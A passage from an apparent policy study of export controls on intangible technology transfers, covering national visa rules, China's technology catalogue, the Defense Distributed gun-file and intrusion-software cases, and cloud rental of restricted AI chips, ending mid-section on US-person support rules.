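European governments have often used visas, rather than export licenses, to control what foreigners learn in their countries. In 2018, according to Bromley and Maletta, Britain required postgraduates from outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland to get a security certificate before studying certain sensitive subjects. France required researchers of any nationality to get clearance to work in protected laboratories. Dutch courts ruled that screening students by nationality was discriminatory unless an international obligation required it. The Netherlands could therefore exclude students with plausible links to North Korea's nuclear program, which was under United Nations sanctions, but could not do the same for other countries that worried the Dutch government.

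The Netherlands was stricter about publication. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus University, had shown how a strain of bird flu could be adapted to spread between mammals. Dutch officials made him apply for an export license before publishing the work. He received one, then challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the paper was basic scientific research and that its contents were already public. A court upheld the requirement in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court declined to decide the question, because the university had received its license and so had suffered no harm.

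*Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley 2019), another SIPRI study, reports that Germany's export office has given researchers more protection. The office's guidance exempts basic research because the German constitution guarantees freedom of research. Fouchier might not have needed a license in Germany, although Germany and the Netherlands were applying the same EU regulation.

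### Japan and Australia tighten the rules at home

Japan used to treat foreigners as residents once they had lived in the country for six months or taken a job there, and companies could then share controlled technology with them without a license. Since May 2022, a company or university may need a license to share it with a resident who is under strong foreign influence. This includes people who work for a foreign government or company under contract, those who receive a large share of their income from a foreign government, and those who act on its instructions. The rule also applies to Japanese citizens, so a Japanese professor with a large foreign government grant could be covered while a Chinese colleague without such ties was not. This is a better test of loyalty than nationality, but employers have to rely heavily on what people disclose about their income and contracts.

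Australia's approach is closer to the American one. In 2024 Parliament made it an offense, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. Australian citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, and the law exempts nationals of the United States, Britain and about two dozen other countries. It also restricts passing on controlled items that have already left Australia and providing certain military services abroad. These offenses took effect in March 2025. A separate 2024 law limits the work that former defense staff may do for foreign militaries.

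### China's technology catalogue

Besides a conventional list of dual-use items, China has a catalogue of technologies, including ordinary commercial ones, whose export it prohibits or restricts. To export a restricted technology, a company needs approval from commerce officials before it starts substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer. After signing the contract, it must obtain a license, and the contract takes effect only when the license is issued.

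These rules define an export as a transfer of technology abroad through trade, investment or cooperation, including patent licenses and technical services. Selling a company can therefore count as exporting its know-how.

The catalogue became important to the technology industry in August 2020, when President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, its video app. On August 28 the Chinese government revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. The new restricted entries included technology for personalized recommendations based on data analysis, which TikTok uses to choose videos for its users. A Chinese trade professor told the state news agency that ByteDance might need a license and should consider pausing the sale talks. ByteDance said it would comply.

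The sale did not go through, partly because of the catalogue and partly because American courts blocked the US government's attempt to ban the app, which reduced the pressure to sell. But the new catalogue entry outlasted Trump's order. In September 2025, when the two governments agreed on the outline of a deal, Chinese officials said that the deal included licensing the algorithm and that they would review the export of TikTok's technology under Chinese law. The American joint venture that took over in January 2026 was to retrain the algorithm on data from American users. ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and a minority stake in the venture.

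China has since considered using its technology export rules on an AI company. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, which makes an AI agent and had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. The following month the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with the laws on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. If Manus had developed restricted technology in China, the relevant export could have happened when the company moved to Singapore, before Meta made an offer.

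Rules about contracts do little to stop an engineer from taking a job abroad. In March 2025 news outlets reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, faced limits on foreign travel. Such limits protect know-how more directly than the catalogue does, but they are much harder on the employees.

### Looking for a transfer without a customs record

Most of these governments, though not China's, belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has also controlled some hacking software since 2013. Its *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) calls for national laws to define what counts as an intangible export and when it occurs, but does not propose definitions. Members also supported exempting public information and basic research. The document recommends that exporters record what technology they sent under license, to whom and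 between which dates. It also recommends that governments identify holders of controlled technology, explain the rules to them, inspect their records and, where national law allows, put suspected violators under surveillance.

Customs officers can do little to enforce these controls. Bauer and Bromley pointed out that to catch someone carrying a controlled design on a flash drive, an officer would have to stop the right traveler, look at the drive and recognize that the file was controlled. This is very unlikely without a tip-off. Catching an email would require intercepting communications, and governments vary widely in their legal power to do so.

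Audits are more promising because they can cover many transfers at once. The Council of the European Union advised auditors to look for companies that let customers download software with a password, or that send engineers abroad to install equipment or train its users. Auditors could then compare each company's licenses with its contracts, invoices, travel reports and server logs. For instance, a service contract with a foreign factory would be worth investigating if the company had no technology license.

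Auditing also has limits. Few countries had specialized export control auditors in 2019, although Germany and the Netherlands had experts in computer forensics. Even a skilled auditor may struggle to tell whether a company has falsified its records. Dutch customs officials doubted that they could check the security measures they demanded for cloud storage. Advice given in person may leave no record except a travel receipt.

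Governments also use registrations for general licenses to decide which companies to inspect. Britain, for example, inspects companies that hold these "open" licenses, and considers a company's record with individual licenses before granting an open one. In 2024, 12,093 exporters were using EU-wide general licenses, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Registration identifies companies that are trying to follow the rules, but a company that intends to break them has little reason to register. According to the Council's note, the most successful enforcement had in many instances begun when someone informed the authorities.

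### Why there are so few prosecutions

By December 2019 no EU country appeared to have prosecuted anyone for an intangible transfer, according to Bauer and Bromley. One reason is that several member states had little or no experience of prosecuting export control violations of any kind. Cases involving goods are also slow. Spanish police arrested four people in 2014 over an attempt to send two metal-forming machines and related technology to Iran, and the case had still not reached trial more than five years later. Police had machines to seize in that case, but a prosecutor with only an email has to show that its contents were on the control list and, in many countries, that the sender knew the transfer was illegal.

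EU governments reported 270 infringements of the dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 in 2023, and imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. These totals include violations involving goods, so they do not show whether governments have become better at detecting illegal exports by email.

The lack of prosecutions is weak evidence of how many illegal transfers took place. Officials may have missed some transfers, settled cases with a warning, or dropped them because the law was unclear. It also does not show that companies ignored the rules, since some exporters do apply for permission to share know-how. In 2024 EU governments issued individual licenses worth €2.1 billion for nuclear technology alone. Roth's conviction in the United States suggests that prosecutors can win such cases when colleagues can testify to what the defendant knew.

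The harm done by the undetected transfers is also hard to judge. Bromley and Maletta reviewed past cases involving nuclear, biological and conventional weapons, and found that technical data often had limited effect unless someone also taught the recipient how to use it. Even data and teaching together often achieved less without controlled equipment. These findings agree with the Bucy report on the value of active help, and they give investigators a reason to trace the equipment, which they can find. But Bromley and Maletta warned that the effects of data, teaching and equipment were difficult to separate in any particular case.

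## Gun blueprints and hacking tools: two attempts to control files online, 2012 to 2022

Bromley and Maletta found in past weapons cases that technical data is often of little use abroad without a teacher or the right equipment. A file that an ordinary machine can run requires much less teaching or special equipment. In the 2010s the US government tried to control two kinds of these files, instructions for making guns and software for breaking into computers. Anyone who had the files could copy them, and many people had lawful reasons to want them.

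### The Liberator files

Defense Distributed, a Texas group that promotes access to guns, began posting gun files online in 2012. The best known were for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol whose parts can be made on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files hundreds of thousands of times, according to the dissent in the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

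The group also wrote files that let the Ghost Gunner, a small computer-controlled milling machine it sold, finish an AR-15 lower receiver. The lower receiver is the only part of the rifle that federal law treats as a firearm, and it ordinarily carries the serial number. A rifle built this way would be untraceable. Americans could lawfully make such guns for themselves and share the files with one another, so the dispute was only about foreigners' access to the files.

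On May 8, 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed to take the files down. It said the files might be technical data about firearms on the Munitions List, and that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export, so the group needed approval first. The ITAR exclude information in the public domain, but the department held that a person needs its approval to put technical data there. In 1981 Justice Department lawyers had warned against applying the rules this way to speakers with no foreign partner. According to the dissenting judge, Edith Jones, the department had never before taken action against anyone for posting files on the internet.

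Defense Distributed removed the files and asked the State Department which of them the Munitions List covered. The department was supposed to answer within 45 days, but took nearly two years and refused to clear most of them. Copies remained on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. The department did not restrict exports of the Ghost Gunner milling machine or its manual, only the files for making a receiver with it. Foreign buyers could therefore get the machine, although shipments of it would have been easier to stop than the files.

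### Why the court would not let the files out

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to post its files while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused in September 2016 by two votes to one. Judge Eugene Davis compared the harm a wrong decision would do to each side, without deciding whether the files were speech or whether posting them was an export. If the court kept the files offline and the group later won, the group would have lost its rights only temporarily. If the court allowed posting and the government later won, the files would stay on foreign websites "essentially forever".

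The group had argued that keeping the files offline was pointless because anyone could already get them from The Pirate Bay. Davis saw this as a reason to keep them offline, since a court could not recall a file once it was out. Defense Distributed also had new files it had not yet released, including those for the Ghost Gunner.

A court that follows his argument, weighing a temporary delay against a permanent release, will side with the government at the preliminary stage in almost any case about unpublished files, however weak the government's legal theory is. Jones objected that even a brief restriction on speech is an irreparable injury, and this one had lasted more than three years. She also pointed out that information about making weapons was already easy to find online. The majority replied that the world was not yet full of people who could make untraceable guns "with virtually no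 technical skill".

### The settlement and the states

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In April 2018 the government was still arguing that printable guns threatened world peace and national security, but later that month it agreed to settle, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). The State Department agreed to approve the files for unlimited public release and to exclude them temporarily from the Munitions List. It also paid $39,581 in costs, WorldECR (2018) reported.

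Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the release. Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, issued a restraining order hours before the planned upload, according to Export Law Blog's *Federal Court Incorrectly Says DDTC Jumped the Gun on Gun Printing Plans* (2018). Lasnik later threw out the approval and the change to the list in *Order Invalidating July 27, 2018, Temporary Modification and Letter* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington). The department had spent years calling the files a danger and had not adequately explained why it reversed its position.

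New Jersey's attorney general had also threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing files for the state's residents. From August to November 2018, the group sold the files by mail, on USB drives and memory cards.

### A narrower rule at Commerce

In January 2020 the government moved most civilian guns and their related technology from the Munitions List to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said this would not deregulate them, since exporters would still need authorization for every country. But the EAR excludes published software and technology, so anyone could have freed a gun file from control by posting it publicly. BIS therefore added section 734.7(c), which keeps some gun files under control even after publication.

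In the current text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the exception applies to software or technology for producing a listed firearm, or its frame or receiver. The file must have been posted on the internet in an electronic format and be "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. BIS's two example formats are AMF, which describes the shape of an object to be printed, and G-code, which lists the movements a machine should make.

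How someone shares a plan can therefore matter as much as what it contains. Commerce officials said that plans posted online would need a license but plans distributed by mail or in person would not (Levinson, 2020, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Trump Administration Rules For 3D-Printed Guns*). The encryption rules made a similar distinction, allowing Philip Karn to export a book of code but not a disk. The distinction is better justified for guns, because making one from a printed drawing still takes a machinist's skill, while making one from a ready file mostly takes the right machine.

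The boundary is hard to apply to design files. Defense Distributed says its computer-aided design files are not ready for insertion, but common software can often convert such files into printer instructions. Publishers who are unsure can ask BIS for a free classification, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Bureau of Industry and Security imposes EAR restrictions on 3D printed guns*.

More than 20 states also sued over the transfer, and in March 2020 Richard Jones, another federal judge in Seattle, blocked it for the printable files. For over a year, Commerce controlled the guns while State controlled the files for printing them. A divided Ninth Circuit panel lifted the injunction in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). The majority held that courts could not review the decision to take items off the Munitions List, much as Judge Richey had refused to review the classification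 of Karn's disk. The files moved to Commerce on May 26, 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021).

### The files and the lawsuits now

Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020. It now excludes people outside the United States, and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license, according to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The 1996 encryption rules had required websites to screen visitors in much the same way.

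New Jersey passed a law in November 2018 that makes it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state files for printing guns. Defense Distributed argued that the law violated the First Amendment. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case, ruling that the amendment covers code only when the use at issue communicates ideas. The group had not explained what its files expressed, and had turned down a chance to add that explanation.

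In August the group asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue on its behalf that the Third Circuit's test conflicts with *Junger*, in which the Sixth Circuit treated source code as protected speech and left its function for a later stage of the analysis. According to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the justices had not yet announced whether they would hear the case. The case concerns a state law, but a ruling could also affect federal licensing of code.

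The original files were still on The Pirate Bay in 2016, and Blackman and Flores say that millions of downloads followed the releases of 2012–2013 and 2018. No public count separates American from foreign downloads. The controls had more effect on files that the group had not yet posted. By the 2016 ruling, the group had released nothing new online without approval since the department's letter. The government could delay a publisher in Texas who faced up to 20 years in prison, but it could not put the same pressure on strangers who already had copies.

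### How a control on hacking tools reached bug reports

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their control list, mainly to restrict surveillance tools that governments were using against dissidents. They defined it as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. To meet the definition, the software must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

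The members controlled the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. That exclusion spared people who had a sample of malicious code, including the victims of an attack. However, a separate entry covered technology for the "development" of intrusion software, a term that includes research, design and testing.

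Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a Korean company's phone and writes a short program, called an exploit, that uses the flaw to take over the phone. She then emails the company an explanation of how the exploit gets past the phone's defenses, which the company needs to reproduce the problem and check its repair. The same explanation would help a spy build a hacking tool, so on a natural reading it was controlled technology.

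The entry for programs caused trouble for defensive testing, in which companies hire specialists to break into their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. These specialists use software that generates exploits, delivers them and communicates with the computers it has taken over. Neither entry depended on whether the computer's owner had agreed to the attack.

### The proposal that BIS withdrew

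On May 20, 2015, BIS proposed American rules that would have required companies to get a license to send the controlled items to any country except Canada, with almost no license exceptions. BIS also planned to presume against approving items that contained or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. Researchers regularly work with such flaws, since any newly discovered flaw is unknown to the maker until somebody reports it.

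Officials answered that they did not intend to control the discovery or reporting of a flaw, only information about how to build an exploit for it. Researchers replied that a useful report often includes that information. Under the deemed export rule, a company might also have needed a license before an American engineer could discuss an exploit with an Indian colleague in the same office. Google told BIS that it would have to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licenses to cover its emails, bug-tracking systems and conversations.

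The exclusion for published information also created a bad incentive. A researcher could post the full details of a flaw for everyone, including criminals, without a license, but she might have needed one to privately tell the foreign company that could fix it.

BIS received nearly 300 comments and withdrew the proposal. European Union countries had no equivalent of the deemed export rule and had been applying the same list entries since the end of 2014 with less protest, which suggests that the American additions caused part of the trouble. But the Wassenaar controls also caused problems outside the United States. In 2015, legal uncertainty about them led HP to pull out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where competitors demonstrate new flaws so that manufacturers can repair them.

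### Rewriting the text

In 2016 the US government agreed to renegotiate the control. Its delegation included security specialists such as Katie Moussouris, who had run programs that pay researchers for reporting flaws. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

They defined vulnerability disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. They defined cyber incident response as exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The Ohio researcher's email therefore falls outside the control, but the same text sent to someone who wants to break into phones may fall within it.

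The members also narrowed the entry for programs, which had covered software that operates or communicates with intrusion software. They changed this wording to "command and control", which describes a tool for directing attacks better than it describes an ordinary security product. They also exempted programs limited to delivering software updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

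### License Exception ACE

BIS published its second version of the rule in October 2021, and it took effect on March 7, 2022. The rule put the items on the Commerce Control List and created License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lets companies send the controlled tools and technology to most of the world without a license if the recipient and the purpose qualify.

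The exception does not cover the countries under the strictest American embargoes, which in 2021 were Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. It generally excludes government users from a longer list of countries that raise security or weapons concerns, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. It also excludes most private users in the countries of greatest security concern and those under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia.

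A company that sells testing software could therefore supply a German bank or a private Saudi oil firm under the exception, but would need a license to supply a Saudi ministry or a private security firm in China. It could still supply a private Chinese bank, because BIS made allowances for financial companies, insurers, civilian hospitals and subsidiaries of American firms. Private users in China can also receive the tools for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Foreign employees in the United States mostly qualify as well, so sharing the tools with them usually requires no license.

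For all destinations, exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorization. BIS thus made consent the test, which the 2013 text had failed to do.

Judging the recipient is also difficult. Microsoft objected that people working together on a flaw may not know whether one of them is acting for a government, and that checking could delay urgent repairs. BIS kept the restriction when it finalized the rule in May 2022. Customers can also lie about their plans, which was the Bucy group's complaint about promises of civilian use.

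### Files without customers

BIS could not easily have used the same approach for gun files. ACE works when an exporter can check a customer's country, employer and purpose, but someone who posts a file for everyone has no customer to check. Officials had to control the posting or leave the file uncontrolled. Defense Distributed's screening lets it check downloaders somewhat as an exporter checks customers, but it cannot stop an approved American from passing on a copy.

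A ban on publishing exploits, modeled on section 734.7(c), would have hurt computer defenders, because they learn from published attacks. BIS left the published exclusion in place for intrusion software, so a free testing toolkit on a public website generally stays outside the EAR, whoever downloads it. The 2021 rule mainly affects products and know-how that a company keeps private, and any help it sells with them.

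The State Department demanded that people get approval before posting technical data about ordinary guns. A narrower ban later replaced that demand, and it covers posting without a license gun files that are ready to load into a machine. BIS kept the list entries from the hacking proposal but dropped the near-universal license requirement and the presumption that it would deny licenses for zero-day exploits.

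## Cloud computing and the meaning of export, 2009 to 2025

License Exception ACE depends on the exporter knowing who will receive a hacking tool. A cloud provider could also check its customers, but it might not send them anything. Customers pay to store files or run programs over the internet on the provider's computers in a data center. When American companies began selling this service around the world, the regulations did not make clear whether they were exporting.

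In a paper for the Brookings Institution, John Villasenor saw an inherent tension between cloud computing and export controls. The cloud is supposed to free people from tracking where their data goes, while export rules depend largely on where it goes. A company could accidentally export a controlled drawing if its provider copied the file to a server abroad. A foreigner could also use a powerful American computer without anything controlled leaving the country.

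### Three letters from BIS

BIS first addressed these problems in advisory opinions, which are letters applying the rules to facts that a company describes. In October 2008 a company asked whether the EAR covered the sale of computing power over the internet. BIS treated computing power as a service and replied on January 13, 2009, that the EAR did not cover such sales, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

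If a provider sent customers controlled software for connecting to its computers, or unpublished manuals and advice on using them, the export rules still applied to what it sent. The company told BIS that the connecting software was generally open source, and published software falls outside the EAR.

BIS also had to decide who was the exporter of the results. An engineer in Brazil might run a design program on a server in Virginia and download the output. BIS said the provider would not be the exporter unless it was acting as the customer's agent. The engineer could not be the exporter either, because the EAR defined an exporter as a person in the United States. This seemed to leave nobody to apply for a license, even if the output was controlled technology.

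One part of the EAR did restrict remote use. License Exception APP let companies ship certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS said this condition was meant for individual machines whose users were identifiable, and did not apply when a cloud service spread work across so many machines that nobody could tell which ones a customer was using. Otherwise, BIS reasoned, the condition could also affect machines never shipped under the exception.

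Providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. But even if nothing was exported, Americans still needed a license to provide a service they knew would directly assist chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. This rule was unlikely to affect many cloud providers, however, since the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running.

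In an opinion dated January 11, 2011, BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export if its foreign network administrators might see customers' controlled files while monitoring the servers. BIS reasoned that it does not, because the provider is not the exporter of those files. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national is a deemed exporter even if it exports nothing. The blog also noted that BIS had not addressed the liability of a customer who stored drawings where foreign staff could read them. According to a summary by the lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014), the opinion covered only customers' content, so a provider might still need a license to show its foreign administrators other controlled technology.

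By 2013 BIS was the only major export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013). Its next opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with online stores whose customers used programs on the provider's server instead of downloading them. A company had asked about encryption products that BIS restricted for many foreign governments. BIS answered that those governments could use the software on an American server without a license because no software was exported, but that technology might still be exported.

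A foreign government could therefore use every feature of a program even if it might need a license to download it. BIS described a user who sends data to a server and gets the processed data back, which is also how people use a hosted AI model. The opinions did not mention AI, though, and BIS warned that its answers depended on the facts each company had described.

DeButts called the three opinions an effective safe harbor for cloud providers, who still had to screen the parties they dealt with. It did not cover Treasury Department sanctions, which can prohibit services as well as goods. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that an American provider serving a user in Iran would violate those rules even if BIS saw no export. Sanctions can cover remote use more easily because they apply to dealings with a country or person, whether or not an item is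 transferred.

### Encryption as a way to comply

The advisory opinions did little to help American companies that wanted to store their own controlled files in the cloud. BIS addressed storage in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which created the exemption for encrypted files and took effect on September 1 of that year.

BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* exempts a file only if it is unclassified and encrypted end to end, with encryption that complies with the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or is at least as effective. The owner also must not deliberately store the file in a country under a US arms embargo, but a file that passes through such a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

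"End-to-end" means that the data stays unreadable between the sender's "security boundary", such as an office network, and the recipient's, and that no third party is given the means to decrypt it. BIS's first draft would have allowed only the intended recipient to decrypt the data. Companies explained that their own systems often decrypt and re-encrypt data in transit, and BIS changed the definition to allow this inside a security boundary. A boundary cannot extend beyond one country, so a company with offices in Ohio and Canada has to encrypt a file before sending it from one to the other.

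The rule is better suited to storage than to computing because the provider cannot have the key. A server ordinarily has to decrypt a drawing before an engineer can edit it, and if a provider does this on its own machines in Singapore, the company probably cannot rely on the rule.

A similar State Department rule for military technical data took effect on March 25, 2020. According to eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the data also must not be sent from an embargoed country. The intended recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone authorized to receive the data.

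Several commenters wanted protection for cloud customers whose providers had promised by contract not to store data in a prohibited country. The State Department said in the Federal Register that this would not serve national security and that it would consider possible violations case by case. It also said that no export would occur if a foreign intelligence service collected a properly encrypted file in transit.

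The State Department's rule requires encryption outside the FIPS standard to be at least as strong as a 128-bit key. Exporters can avoid needing a license by using this kind of encryption, which itself required an export license in the 1990s.

### Renting restricted chips

BIS wrote its cloud rules mainly for software and technical files. AI gave the government a reason to restrict computing power itself, because training an advanced model can take thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks. The October 2022 controls required licenses to export the most advanced chips to China.

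A Chinese company could not avoid the controls by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license to send the chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS had adopted this requirement before January 2025.

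But under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, the company could rent time on the same chips. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, an analysis of a 2024 proposal to regulate cloud providers, cited public reports that Chinese companies were training AI models on restricted chips in American and foreign data centers. The scale of these rentals is hard to measure because, unlike chip shipments, they leave no customs records.

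An inspector could visit a data center that rents out its chips and find every chip at the location listed on its export papers, even while a company that could not have bought the chips was training a model on them. Rental does give the government one advantage over a sale, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but the provider has to know who its customers are to use that power.

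### The proposal to identify customers

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers of rented servers and storage ("infrastructure as a service") to verify the identity of their foreign customers. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), BIS reported that providers had no standard practice for this and that most asked for an email address and a payment method.

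The Commerce Department relied on emergency economic powers and two executive orders rather than on the EAR, so it did not have to treat a server rental as an export. President Trump's order of January 19, 2021, targeted hackers, who could rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to others. Foreign resellers made these customers harder to trace because the resellers might not record their identities. President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, also called for reports on AI training.

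Under the proposal, providers would have to keep records of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers check identities too. They would also have to report to the department any transaction they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model that might be used for cyberattacks. The department would set the technical threshold for such a model and update it as the technology changed.

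The proposal would have required providers to report a training run, but not to stop it. The department could have barred certain foreign customers from opening or keeping accounts, but only after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity by them or in their country. A Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot might not have met that condition. Crowell & Moring, however, thought the proposal could end China's remote access to restricted chips.

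Some companies and other commenters on an earlier version had doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers would get around them. This objection is weaker for AI training, because it is harder to hide who is renting thousands of chips for weeks than who is renting one server for a day. Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States, a risk that also applies to AI companies.

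On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order stayed in place, and a later presidential notice still listed it among the measures against cyberattacks. But the Commerce Department had not issued a final rule on customer identification by the end of 2025.

### The May 2025 policy statement

BIS then turned to its existing powers over weapons and foreign military intelligence. *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing*, issued on May 13, 2025, updated the agency's earlier advisory opinions without withdrawing them. BIS said access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China and other embargoed countries with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

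The statement warned three groups that they might need a license. The first was companies that sell chips to a foreign cloud provider knowing that it will use them to train models for customers headquartered in those countries. The second was foreign providers that already have the chips and begin using them for such customers. The third was Americans who support the training in any way, including through a contract or a job.

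The warning to foreign providers relied on BIS's 2016 decision to count a change in an item's use as an in-country transfer, even if the item stayed with the same owner. Four commenters had objected that this extended the controls to changes that exporters could not know about or prevent. BIS replied that licensing an export for one use did not mean approving every other use in the same country. Under this definition, a data center in Malaysia could "transfer" its chips without moving them, by starting to train a different customer's model.

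BIS was less clear about what a company had to know before it needed a license. It first referred to knowledge that a model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but its descriptions of the three situations mentioned only knowledge that the chips would train models for a company from one of the listed countries. Read together, these passages suggest that having a Chinese customer does not trigger the license requirement unless the provider has reason to expect a prohibited use. But "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a cautious provider might turn the customer away rather than estimate the likelihood of military use.

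Guidance published the same day encouraged such caution. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, BIS considered it a warning sign if a cloud provider buying chips could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. BIS also advised companies to look more closely at data centers able to supply at least 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips. An eight-chip Nvidia H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts could run roughly 8,000 of those chips. The checks mattered most for providers outside a group of mainly allied countries, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

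BIS also warned that foreign companies could be added to its Entity List even if they had broken no rule. Companies on the list generally need a license to receive American items. A company could be added for training AI models that might support weapons or military intelligence in the listed countries. For a data center that depends on American chips, losing its supply could be a more serious threat than a fine.

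### The rules at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, a supplier still needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Shanghai company or to its subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary could generally rent the same chips in Malaysia to train a commercial chatbot without anyone needing a license for the rental. A license could be required if the provider, or an American helping it, knew that the model was meant for a prohibited military use. BIS's policy statement covered only training, so the agency had not said how it would treat a customer that rented chips to run a finished model.

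Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, wanted to give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote use of restricted items. Cloud companies had an interest in keeping the distinction between a service and an export, because it had let them serve most foreign customers without a license since 2009.

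## Controls on US persons who support foreign military and intelligence services, 1990 to 2026

The distinction between a service and an export, which protected cloud companies, matters less when the customer is a foreign army or intelligence agency. The United States can require its citizens, residents and companies to get a license to work for some of these customers, even if nothing crosses a border. The State Department does this through its rules on defense services, and BIS through section 744.6 of the EAR. An American engineer who repairs a foreign-made missile at a foreign base with local tools exports no item but may still need a license.

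### Help as an export

As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations section *Defense service* defines the term to include helping a foreign person design, build, test, repair, operate or use a defense article. Giving a foreign person controlled technical data also counts, as does training foreign military units, whether in a classroom, by correspondence course or through "military advice". The rule applies to help for allies as well as adversaries.

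The State Department requires Americans to get approval before training foreign forces, even if they use only public information. Anyone may read an infantry manual in a library or mail a copy abroad, but a retired officer needs approval to train a foreign battalion with it. The Bucy report helps to explain the difference, since an instructor, unlike a book, can answer questions and correct mistakes.

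The usual form of approval is a technical assistance agreement, a contract that the State Department reviews before work starts. The agreement names the parties and describes the help, so officials can allow training on one radar and forbid it on another. They can also set conditions on how the customer uses the help.

Ordinary work can become a defense service if it is done on a defense article. If an owner adds certain protective equipment to an aircraft, the aircraft may become a defense article, and helping a foreign operator maintain it then needs approval. In August 2026 the State Department excluded some aircraft modified in this way from the Munitions List.

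Apart from military training, the definition covers only activities that involve a defense article or technical data, so an American who uses ordinary commercial software to analyze information for a foreign intelligence agency may fall outside it.

### Section 744.6 and weapons programs

In December 1990, as the United States prepared for war with Iraq, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. The control lists missed some kinds of help for weapons programs, and the initiative was meant to cover them. The Commerce Department's 1991 rules restricted Americans' activities, including transport, in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In 1994 President Clinton ordered the department to keep these controls (BIS, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls*, 2024). In the 2011 Code of Federal Regulations, the section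 *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* still dealt only with weapons programs.

The current *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids Americans to "support" certain activities without a license. Support includes moving an item between or within foreign countries, or arranging its shipment, when the American knows that a weapons program will use it. These provisions apply to items that are not subject to the EAR, so an American broker in Dubai may need a license to send a German machine to a missile plant in another country.

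Support also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the weapons program. Examples include financing, negotiating and servicing equipment. The threshold is low because the person only has to know that the work *may* help. In 2024 BIS proposed to exempt purely administrative services, which suggests that an accountant who runs the payroll at a missile plant might now need a license.

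BIS refuses licenses for work that would make a material contribution to one of these weapons programs, and no license exceptions apply. Section 744.6 does not apply when another department already requires a license for the activity or prohibits it. If the engineer at the foreign base is providing a defense service, she applies to the State Department instead of BIS.

### Armies and their intelligence branches

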